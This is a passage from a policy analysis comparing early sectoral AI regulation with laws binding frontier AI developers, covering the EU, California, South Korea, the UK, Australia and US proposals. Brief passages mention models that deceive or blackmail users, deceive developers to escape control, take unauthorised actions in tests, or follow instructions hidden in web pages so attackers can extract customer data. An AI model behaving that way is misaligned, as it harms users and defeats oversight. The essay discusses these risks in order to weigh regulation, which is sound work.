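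The need for approval explains early action on medical devices much better than it explains early action across health care as a whole. A hospital doesn't need a device regulator's approval to draft letters with a general chatbot, but it does depend on public money. A former official at the agency that runs Medicare, the US health programme for older people, said providers would "leave no rock unturned" to find its latest guidance, because they wanted to be paid. A health regulator or insurer could use that dependence to control hospitals' AI, but the earliest AI documents in health came mainly from the bodies that approve devices.

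### Familiar harms and older models

Regulators in these sectors also needed fewer new rules because AI often causes harms that the law already covers. A false and damaging news story can be libel whether a reporter or a chatbot wrote it, and a missed tumour can lead to a negligence claim whether or not software helped read the scan. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that AI's risks in finance are largely ones that authorities already worry about, such as bad loans, failed systems and mistreated customers, although AI may make some of them worse.

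In some cases the regulator only had to add AI to an existing list. Schwab and colleagues describe AI risk in finance as "a new path to a familiar harm". Banks and other firms in Israel must report suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing, and the authority that receives these reports now tells them to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India's cyber-security agency likewise includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours.

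But regulators can also have reason to do nothing about a familiar harm. If fraud law already covers fraud committed with AI, they don't need a new rule, which may be why so few financial authorities have written separate AI regulations. Injuries at work are also familiar, yet guidance on workplace safety has little force outside large firms. Familiarity helps explain why so many early documents restated old duties, but it explains much less about their timing.

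Banks' long experience with statistical models better explains the timing, at least in finance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents that US regulators withdrew in April 2026: the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, the 2011 guidance on models in general, a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, and a handbook for examiners. The regulators had been extending one approach to new uses for years, so they did not have to start afresh with machine learning.

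Banks have often been early users of technology, from cash machines onwards, as Borgogno and Perrazzelli of the Bank of Italy point out in *From principles to practice* (2025). They cite a 2023 survey in which over 40 percent of financial institutions reported using generative AI. Another survey, which asked a different question, found that only 5.9 percent of US firms were using AI of any kind to produce goods or services in 2024.

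But adoption alone does not bring early rules. Borgogno and Perrazzelli also report growing use of AI in education, where Schwab and colleagues found no provisions that met their criteria. The US agencies' decision to leave generative AI out of their 2026 guidance also suggests that experience with older models can be poor preparation for newer ones.

### Public alarm

The explanations so far fit media badly. Broadcasters hold licences, and Ofcom's 2023 reminder to those in the UK fits the account of supervised firms, but it was late and mild. The stronger rules came from legislatures and electoral bodies, and many applied to anyone who distributed a deepfake, licensed or not.

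Public alarm is a more likely cause. Voters can see a fake video of a candidate, whereas bias in a lending model shows up only when someone compares many decisions. An election also gives politicians a deadline and a personal interest in the problem. The Texan and South Korean bans on deepfakes applied only in the run-up to a vote, which suggests that lawmakers had a particular fear in mind. This is an inference from the content and timing of the laws, and it doesn't show that countries with more worried voters acted sooner.

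In China, the government acted on a concern of its own. Its rules single out services that can sway public opinion, and Borgogno and Perrazzelli describe social control as a priority of Chinese AI policy.

Lawmakers needed something to prohibit as well as a cause for alarm. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions related to general-purpose AI and found them most common where they could be made through existing criminal or online-safety law. Electoral authorities already controlled campaign material, and criminal law already banned much of the same conduct when no AI was involved. In media and elections, lawmakers seem to have acted out of alarm and taken much of the text of the new prohibitions from older offences.

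Political pressure can affect financial regulators too. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reported that the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance that year, after members of parliament criticised regulators. The review came nearly eight years after Singapore's principles, so it does little to explain why finance started early.

### Staff, money and networks

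Regulators need staff who understand AI, and some can afford more than others. The OCC and the FCA raise their income from the firms they supervise, and the FDA collects fees from device makers, while an education ministry usually competes for tax revenue. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) argues that leaving AI to existing regulators works only if they have suitable authority and resources.

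Even so, money doesn't seem to be decisive. Borgogno and Perrazzelli, who work at a central bank, say that market regulators often lack the expertise to prevent misuse of AI and are at a significant disadvantage to private firms. These agencies are short of resources, so they put their core tasks ahead of exploring new technology. This would favour early action in fields where AI was already part of a core task, such as checking a bank's lending models or reviewing a medical device.

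A comparison from Parrillo's interviews is also evidence against staffing as the main cause. A lawyer who had represented companies before both the US pesticide office and the workplace-safety regulator said the pesticide office had even less enforcement capacity relative to its job. Yet pesticide makers worked closely with the office and helped shape its guidance, because they needed its approval. This is one lawyer's impression, but it helps separate the effect of staffing from the effect of needing approval, since finance and health usually have both well-staffed regulators and firms that need their permission.

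In finance, ideas for early AI rules seem to have travelled from national regulators to the most important international network, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), rather than from the network to individual countries. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its decisions are not binding. It published a report on AI and financial stability in 2017, a year before Singapore issued its principles, so the subject was on supervisors' agenda by then, but that report was an assessment of risks. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which recommends twelve practices to financial firms, appeared only in June 2026, as a consultation. It draws on existing work by national authorities and cites documents from Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada.

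Medical-device regulators followed a similar course. The American, Canadian and British agencies agreed on shared principles only after South Korea and the FDA had published their own documents. Such networks probably made later documents more alike and saved smaller regulators some work. It is hard to tell how much of the similarity is copying, because supervisors who face the same banks and technology may well reach the same conclusions independently. A regulator can also pass a borrowed principle on only to firms that have some reason to listen to it.

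### The same conditions for frontier risks

Existing supervision and long use of models best explain why finance acted early. Approval before sale best explains early action on medical devices, and alarm combined with older offences best explains it in media and elections. Schools are a partial exception to the first explanation, since education authorities generally know which schools they oversee and may inspect them, but usually lack power over the companies that sell the software. The table compares these sectors with the developers of frontier models on the conditions that most helped regulators act.

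| Condition | Banks | Medical devices | Media and elections | Schools | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator already has a register of the firms | Yes | Yes | Broadcasters, but not everyone who posts a video | Schools, but not software companies | No |
| Regulator must approve the product first | Rarely for a model | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Not in most countries |
| Existing law already covers the harm | Mostly | Mostly | Often | Sometimes | Mainly when a user causes it |

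No regulator had a register of frontier developers when frontier models appeared. Legislatures can define by law who is regulated, and some have. The EU and South Korea define the models they cover partly by the amount of computation used in training, while the frontier laws in California and New York depend on characteristics of the developer, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains. But each needed a new statute to reach these developers, whereas a bank supervisor can write to the firms already on its list. The public institutes that test frontier models have technical knowledge but, in the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, no enforcement powers, so a developer cannot lose a licence for disregarding their advice.

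A medical device maker must satisfy the FDA's questions about evidence before it can sell a device, but an AI developer can usually release a model without answering equivalent questions or getting a regulator's approval. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Evaluators report that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to do the work. None of the instruments in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires an independent test before release.

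Existing offences are also of limited help. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon commits a serious crime, but the developer who trained the model may have broken no law by giving it that capability. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 concern how people use AI and 24 concern what a system can do. Only one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Autonomy risk has attracted more prohibitions, but nearly three-quarters of those on loss of control are in documents from the UAE, where almost nothing on general-purpose AI is binding. Autonomy risk is also harder to fit into older law. The ban on campaign deepfakes could specify the forbidden act, who commits it and the weeks in which it matters most. But when an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for, there may be no one whose conduct matches an existing offence.

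## The case for regulating AI by its uses, sector by sector

People who want to regulate AI by its uses think the law should apply where AI can harm someone, such as at a bank that refuses a loan or a hospital that misses a tumour. They argue that sector regulators already know these settings and that existing law covers most of what can go wrong in them. Bank and health regulators have no register of frontier developers, but supporters of this approach don't think those regulators need one.

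Wang and colleagues add that a general-purpose model gives a regulator no single problem to solve. Lenders, employers and landlords all use task-specific systems to make decisions about people, so the same few rules, such as a ban on discrimination and a right to an explanation, make sense for all of them. A general-purpose model can make those decisions too, but it can also write a children's story, draft a legal document or check computer code. A parent worries about unsuitable content, a law firm about invented facts and leaked client information, and a software company about security flaws.

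A rule that covers all these uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. The features they still share are mostly technical, such as the amount of computation used to train the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at general-purpose models are often "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold based on computation could cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train.

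Companies can also avoid a rule based on a technical definition by switching techniques. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter a plant's genes at random and may be just as risky. A rule about the safety of the crop would have covered all three methods.

Testing is also easier when the use is known. A lender can check a credit model against records of which past borrowers repaid. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of known outcomes, and testing the model alone leaves out how people will use it. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have made developers assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm.

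They would make an exception for severe risks only as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the risk is plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They discuss biological weapons and loss of control over advanced AI as risks that might qualify. So even this defence of regulating uses does not rule out a law for frontier developers.

### The UK's plan of 2023

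The UK government adopted the sector-led approach in 2018, when it told a parliamentary committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". A white paper in March 2023 set out how the approach should work. According to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

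- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in practice. A medical-device regulator might judge safety by evidence from clinical studies, while a financial regulator might judge fairness by checking whether a lending model disadvantages some customers. The principles had no statutory force, and regulators got no new enforcement powers. The government expected to give regulators a legal duty at a later date to consider the principles, but feared that doing so too early would hold back innovation.

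The white paper also proposed a central team within government to support the regulators. The team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and help regulators issue consistent guidance. Suppose an insurer uses AI to set premiums from customers' health records. The FCA oversees how the insurer treats customers, and the data-protection authority oversees how it uses their records. The central team was meant to notice if the two regulators gave conflicting advice, or if neither dealt with a serious risk. The two already worked together in a forum with Ofcom and the competition authority.

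One attraction of this plan was speed. The College of Policing issued national guidance on live facial recognition under existing data-protection and human-rights law, so police forces did not have to wait for a new statute. But such guidance is only as strong as the law behind it, and not all regulators moved quickly. The equality regulator published nothing on AI between 2018 and 2021.

### Australia and the United States

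The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, reached a similar view. Its *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) describes many of AI's potential harms as "old wine in new bottles". One example is an AI system that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits driving hours, so this use would be illegal without any new AI rule.

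The Commission recommends that governments first check whether existing law deals with a risk, and then whether amending it would be enough. They should write a new rule only if its benefits exceed its costs, and they should compare AI with the realistic alternative. A diagnostic tool that makes some mistakes may still be an improvement in a remote town with no specialist.

Regulating AI by its uses can still include rules for developers. The Commission points out that road-safety law regulates both the car maker and the driver, and it expects AI rules to apply at several points in the supply chain. But it also advises governments to wait and see which uses of general-purpose models develop, since rules against speculative harms could be ineffective or too costly.

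The Commission suggests that existing negligence or consumer law may be adequate where a harm is reversible and money can compensate for it, but a pandemic is not that kind of harm. The paper also excludes artificial general intelligence, so it offers little direct support for waiting to regulate frontier risks.

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing agencies with subject expertise would oversee AI in their sectors, alongside industry-led standards. The framework is only a set of proposals to Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains.

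The White House also proposes barring states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when others use their models unlawfully. This goes further than the Australian argument, which does not rule out holding developers responsible for risks they can control.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

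The administration has therefore accepted that some risks require testing the model itself, whatever its eventual use. But the tests are voluntary, and the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify for testing on that ground alone. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how the arrangement works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August.

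In late September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

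That preference may not be settled policy. A new White House task force was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), which puts its deadline in early 2027. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that the group must reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet.

### Stopping harm downstream of the model

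Sector regulation seems least suited to biological weapons and large cyberattacks, because the attacker may not belong to any regulated sector. Supporters reply that an attacker still has to get past defences in the physical world or in other people's computers, and that governments can strengthen those defences without controlling the model.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton University computer scientists, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people still treated as tools. The essay recommends resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan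 and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the vetoed California bill, and not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor defended this position in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The writer Derek Thompson had argued that AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such a ban restricts companies for harms that have not happened, and puts the burden on the makers of a tool instead of the people who misuse it. They are less worried about voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

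Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is that bans on releasing AI models will not work for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known. They estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the frontier. Keeping a capability out of reach for longer would mean restricting those models too, and probably licensing new releases. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, they argue, governments should put most of their effort into preparing for everyone to have the capability.

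Preparing for cyberattacks mostly means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. Security researchers have long had free automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and often got more out of the tools. The June executive order applies the same idea by setting up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

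For biological weapons, the attacker faces a longer series of obstacles, which Wang and colleagues call a "risk chain". The attacker starts with a harmful intention and an idea, turns the idea into biological data such as a pathogen's genome, and then has to make a live organism from the data, grow it, test it and release it. A chatbot can help most with the early steps, while the later ones still require materials, equipment and practical skill.

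Governments can act at several of the later steps. They can require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders, so that they never ship a dangerous sequence. They can license researchers who handle dangerous organisms, enforce strict laboratory security, and track access to hazardous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest asking trusted experts to try to get past these controls with AI's help, to find gaps. All these measures would also help against an attacker who didn't use AI.

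But AI could weaken some of the obstacles. Wang and colleagues describe how a model might combine several steps into one, speed up slow work, or suggest ways to make a weapon from uncontrolled ingredients. The last is the most serious for this argument because it could bypass the screening. AI is also likely to weaken controls on knowledge, such as removing methods from published papers, more than controls on laboratories and materials.

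The case for resilience does not depend on AI being an ordinary technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but suggests that the policy conclusions may still be right. If attackers are about to become much more capable, defenders have more reason to improve quickly.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that regulators lack the staff and skills. A study that the UK government commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute found "significant readiness gaps" among regulators, and government generally pays less than industry. The white paper proposed sharing expertise through the central team but gave few details of the team's budget or structure. Supporters can fairly reply that a new AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Still, one specialist body would need fewer experts than a dozen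 regulators each building its own team.

Resilience requires even more of government. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor are less confident about the United States in their 2026 essay. They admit that their approach needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the federal government is not known for doing these well. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, because they expect that neglecting it will eventually force governments into harsher and less effective measures.

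Critics also point to activities that have no sector regulator, such as training a frontier model or, in some cases, offering a general chatbot to the public. The UK's central team was supposed to find such gaps, and the government could then legislate for a particular application. The Productivity Commission adds that negligence, privacy and consumer law apply whether or not a sector regulator covers the activity. This answers the objection well for many everyday harms, but negligence claims normally follow an injury, and the Commission acknowledges that courts may take some time to clarify how the law applies to particular uses of AI.

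A harder problem is that a fault in one model can appear in every sector at once. If an update makes a popular model more likely to reveal confidential information, banks, hospitals and schools could all have incidents in the same week, and each regulator might treat its own cases as a local failure. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* warns that even a well-resourced central team would struggle to coordinate everyone involved, and that companies might look for the most lenient interpretation of the principles. It considers the sector-led approach unlikely to be enough for general-purpose AI, given the UK's broader move towards deregulation.

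Better coordination would help regulators recognise a shared fault, much as the American clearinghouse is meant to connect reports of software flaws, but it would not fix the fault. A bank can switch off its assistant, while usually only the developer can correct the underlying model for everyone. Wang and colleagues accept that developers keep control over the core of their systems and should not escape responsibility for harm further down the chain. They also note that there are few such developers, which makes a duty on them easier to supervise than a duty on every customer.

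### What has to be true

For frontier risks, the argument depends on downstream controls working even against people who have a capable model's help. DNA companies would have to catch dangerous orders, including sequences that do not resemble known threats, and hospitals and utilities would have to install patches before attackers exploited the flaws. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate, defenders would have only a few months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

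The argument also assumes that no severe harm arises before deployment. Rules about uses do not apply while a model is still inside the developer's own systems, and no bank or hospital can notice a problem at that stage. If an AI agent can do serious damage during training or testing, as the unauthorised actions in the July 2026 tests suggest it might, the developer may be the only organisation able to prevent it.

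## The case for laws that bind frontier developers

Supporters of a law for frontier developers can accept nearly everything sector regulators do. But they object that rules about uses take effect late and put duties on people who can do little about a dangerous capability.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. (Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.) Products built on a model inherit what it acquires in training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think could include a tendency to deceive people. Users would have little chance of detecting this tendency and might be its victims, so Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it makes little sense to rely on users to guard against an AI system that might blackmail them.

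The developer is in a much better position because it can test the model at different stages of training, retrain it, add safeguards or decide not to release it.

Training doesn't fully determine what a model can do, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many models perform better when they have more computing power to work through a question, and that the software around a model can add to its capabilities. This still favours duties on developers, because they usually also build the most powerful systems that combine a model with such software. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a duty to test has to apply before release.

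A developer can cause some harms without offering a product. It might guard a technical secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to notice that a new employee is a saboteur. It might also use a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. A markets regulator could investigate the trading, but has no say over how an AI company vets its staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that regulating uses is the lighter option. A Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. By comparison, Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten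 frontier developers in the United States. However, the Texas bill is an extreme example, and a ban on one harmful use would cost businesses much less.

### Why gaps between regulators persist

Two American legal scholars have explained why regulators may not fill a gap even after they notice it, although a defender of the sector-led approach might expect them to.

In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), William Buzbee argues that when many public bodies have partial authority over a problem, they tend to regulate it too little. He compares this to a common pasture, which herders overgraze because each gains from adding an animal while all of them share the damage. The body that acts first pays for the research and faces the industry's opposition, while the others share the benefits. If nobody acts, voters can't easily tell whom to blame. Urban sprawl is one example, because local,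 state and federal bodies all influence it and none is in charge.

Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) is about how legislatures divide authority. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies have power over the same matter, and "underlap" when no agency does. A legislature may create an overlap on purpose, so that one agency can act if the other is slow.

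Regulators that share authority can solve Buzbee's problem by agreeing which of them will act, but if none of them has the authority, only the legislature can provide it.

Suppose a popular model follows instructions hidden in web pages, which lets attackers extract customers' details. The banking, health and telecoms regulators all receive complaints. Any one of them could investigate and press for a fix at a cost of £4 million, and the fix would prevent £3 million of harm in each sector. Spending £4 million would prevent £9 million of harm across the country, but no regulator can justify the expense by the benefits to its own sector.

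Now suppose the fix would prevent £5 million of harm in each sector. Each regulator would rather pay than see nothing done, but would prefer that another paid, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If the three decide independently and are equally likely to act, the outcome is stable when each is indifferent between paying and waiting. That happens when the probability that both others wait equals the cost divided by the benefit, or 0.8. Each regulator therefore waits with a probability of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8), and the probability that all three wait is about 72 percent. With only two regulators it would be 64 percent, so adding a third makes inaction more likely.

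Real regulators talk to each other, as the British ones do in their joint forum, and they could agree to share the cost, so the calculation probably exaggerates the problem where they work together closely. But if none of the three has power over how the developer trains the model, pooling their money won't give them that power.

### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which the law would apply to a company because of the kind of company it is and would cover how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its models. Under their sample wording, the law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

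The idea of supervising a company rather than approving each product comes from finance. A drug regulator can approve a product because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so supervisors watch the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and a fault in one model can spread to others. For instance, a developer might use a model with harmful goals to train the next one or to monitor the developer's own security.

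Looking at the whole company could also reveal dangers that tests of single models miss. For example, a developer's most capable model might be able to work on its own for long periods but have no secret information about pathogens, while a weaker model at the same company has some. Each might pass its own test, but the danger depends on who can use them together, which the company's security and internal controls determine.

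A company-wide duty would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their systems, so a law that required a report on every new model would need to define which changes make a model new. Under the Carnegie proposal, a developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. It might also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

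Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the law should be. The mildest version would require only disclosure. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. They think the main task for now is to gather evidence, because experts disagree about how large the risks are.

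In the same month, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended that the UK have a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Under such a system, the law generally sets broad aims and the regulator works out the details, so it could change its demands as the technology changes. The paper also recommended keeping rules on how AI is used and updating the law on discrimination and AI agents.

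Ritchie and colleagues explain that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised doubts about whether the UK's sector-led approach was enough. The government elected in 2024 promised to close the gap but had not done so by July 2025.

### Duties in the EU, California and South Korea

Several legislatures have already put duties on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. But the laws differ widely in which models they cover and what officials can do about a dangerous model.

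The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

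A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter must always consider certain risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, and must give the Commission a report on each covered model by the time they release it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

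The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they find catastrophic risks in their internal use of their models, they must send summaries to the state, so part of the law applies before any customer has the product. But SB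 53 doesn't let state officials block a release.

South Korea's AI Framework Act also uses a threshold of 10^26, but its safety duties apply only if the system meets two further conditions: it uses the most advanced technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must then identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The two extra conditions can only reduce the number of models covered, whereas the European Commission can add models to those covered by the EU's rules.

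| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | South Korea's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26, plus two other conditions |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Can officials add a smaller model? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

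Training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations uses five times the EU's threshold amount, so the developer must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of duties. The same model uses half of California's threshold amount, so the developer can release it there without publishing anything under SB 53. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, so SB 53 would apply if these used more than another 5 × 10^25 operations. In South Korea, the extra training would satisfy only one of the three conditions.

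Under the Carnegie paper's sample trigger, a developer that spent more than $1 billion a year would have duties across all its models, including this one, regardless of the number of operations.

The fines differ even more than the thresholds. For a developer with worldwide sales of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion. South Korea's maximum fine is too small to influence a frontier developer, and its government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

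Other American states have followed California. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared proposals from California, New York and Michigan and found that new state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability after the governor vetoed California's 2024 bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses definitions close to California's but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. New York has thus put a sector regulator in charge of overseeing frontier developers, but it needed a new statute to do so. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as a leading state measure on frontier safety.

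### Three proposals in Congress

Federal proposals have moved quickly towards stronger powers and away from overriding state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

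State definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The draft improved on the state laws by dropping this condition, but it left out cases they include, where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state law.

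The two members introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that this version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The bill generally left the states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

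By early December there were three major proposals, none of which had become law. The table compares them using *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
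| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in the announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

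The SAFE AI Act also best addresses the concern that harm may come before release, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, powers that no bank or hospital regulator has. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

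But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of the duties on developers would not start until the middle of 2028.

### Computation as a measure of danger

Like Wang and colleagues, Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise thresholds based on computation, although they favour regulating developers. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. OpenAI almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations to train o1-mini, yet the model did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

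Even the amount of computation used to train a model is open to dispute. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. The EU's Act counts the computation developers use to generate training data with existing models, but another legislature could exclude it. If a large model produces a more efficient design, the developer might then use that design to build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold.

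Supporters of thresholds can reply that the law often uses rough proxies, and that a threshold only determines whose models need a closer look. If a law instead applied to models with named dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Spending is easier to check than computation and probably changes less from one model to the next. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one.

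A spending threshold would still miss cheap models. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they think frontier developers would still need their own rules because the most advanced models would bring new dangers first.

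### Who checks the developer

Many current duties rely on developers to assess themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, chooses its own tests and decides how much risk to accept. California can fine it for breaking its promises or lying about them, but has little power to make it promise more.

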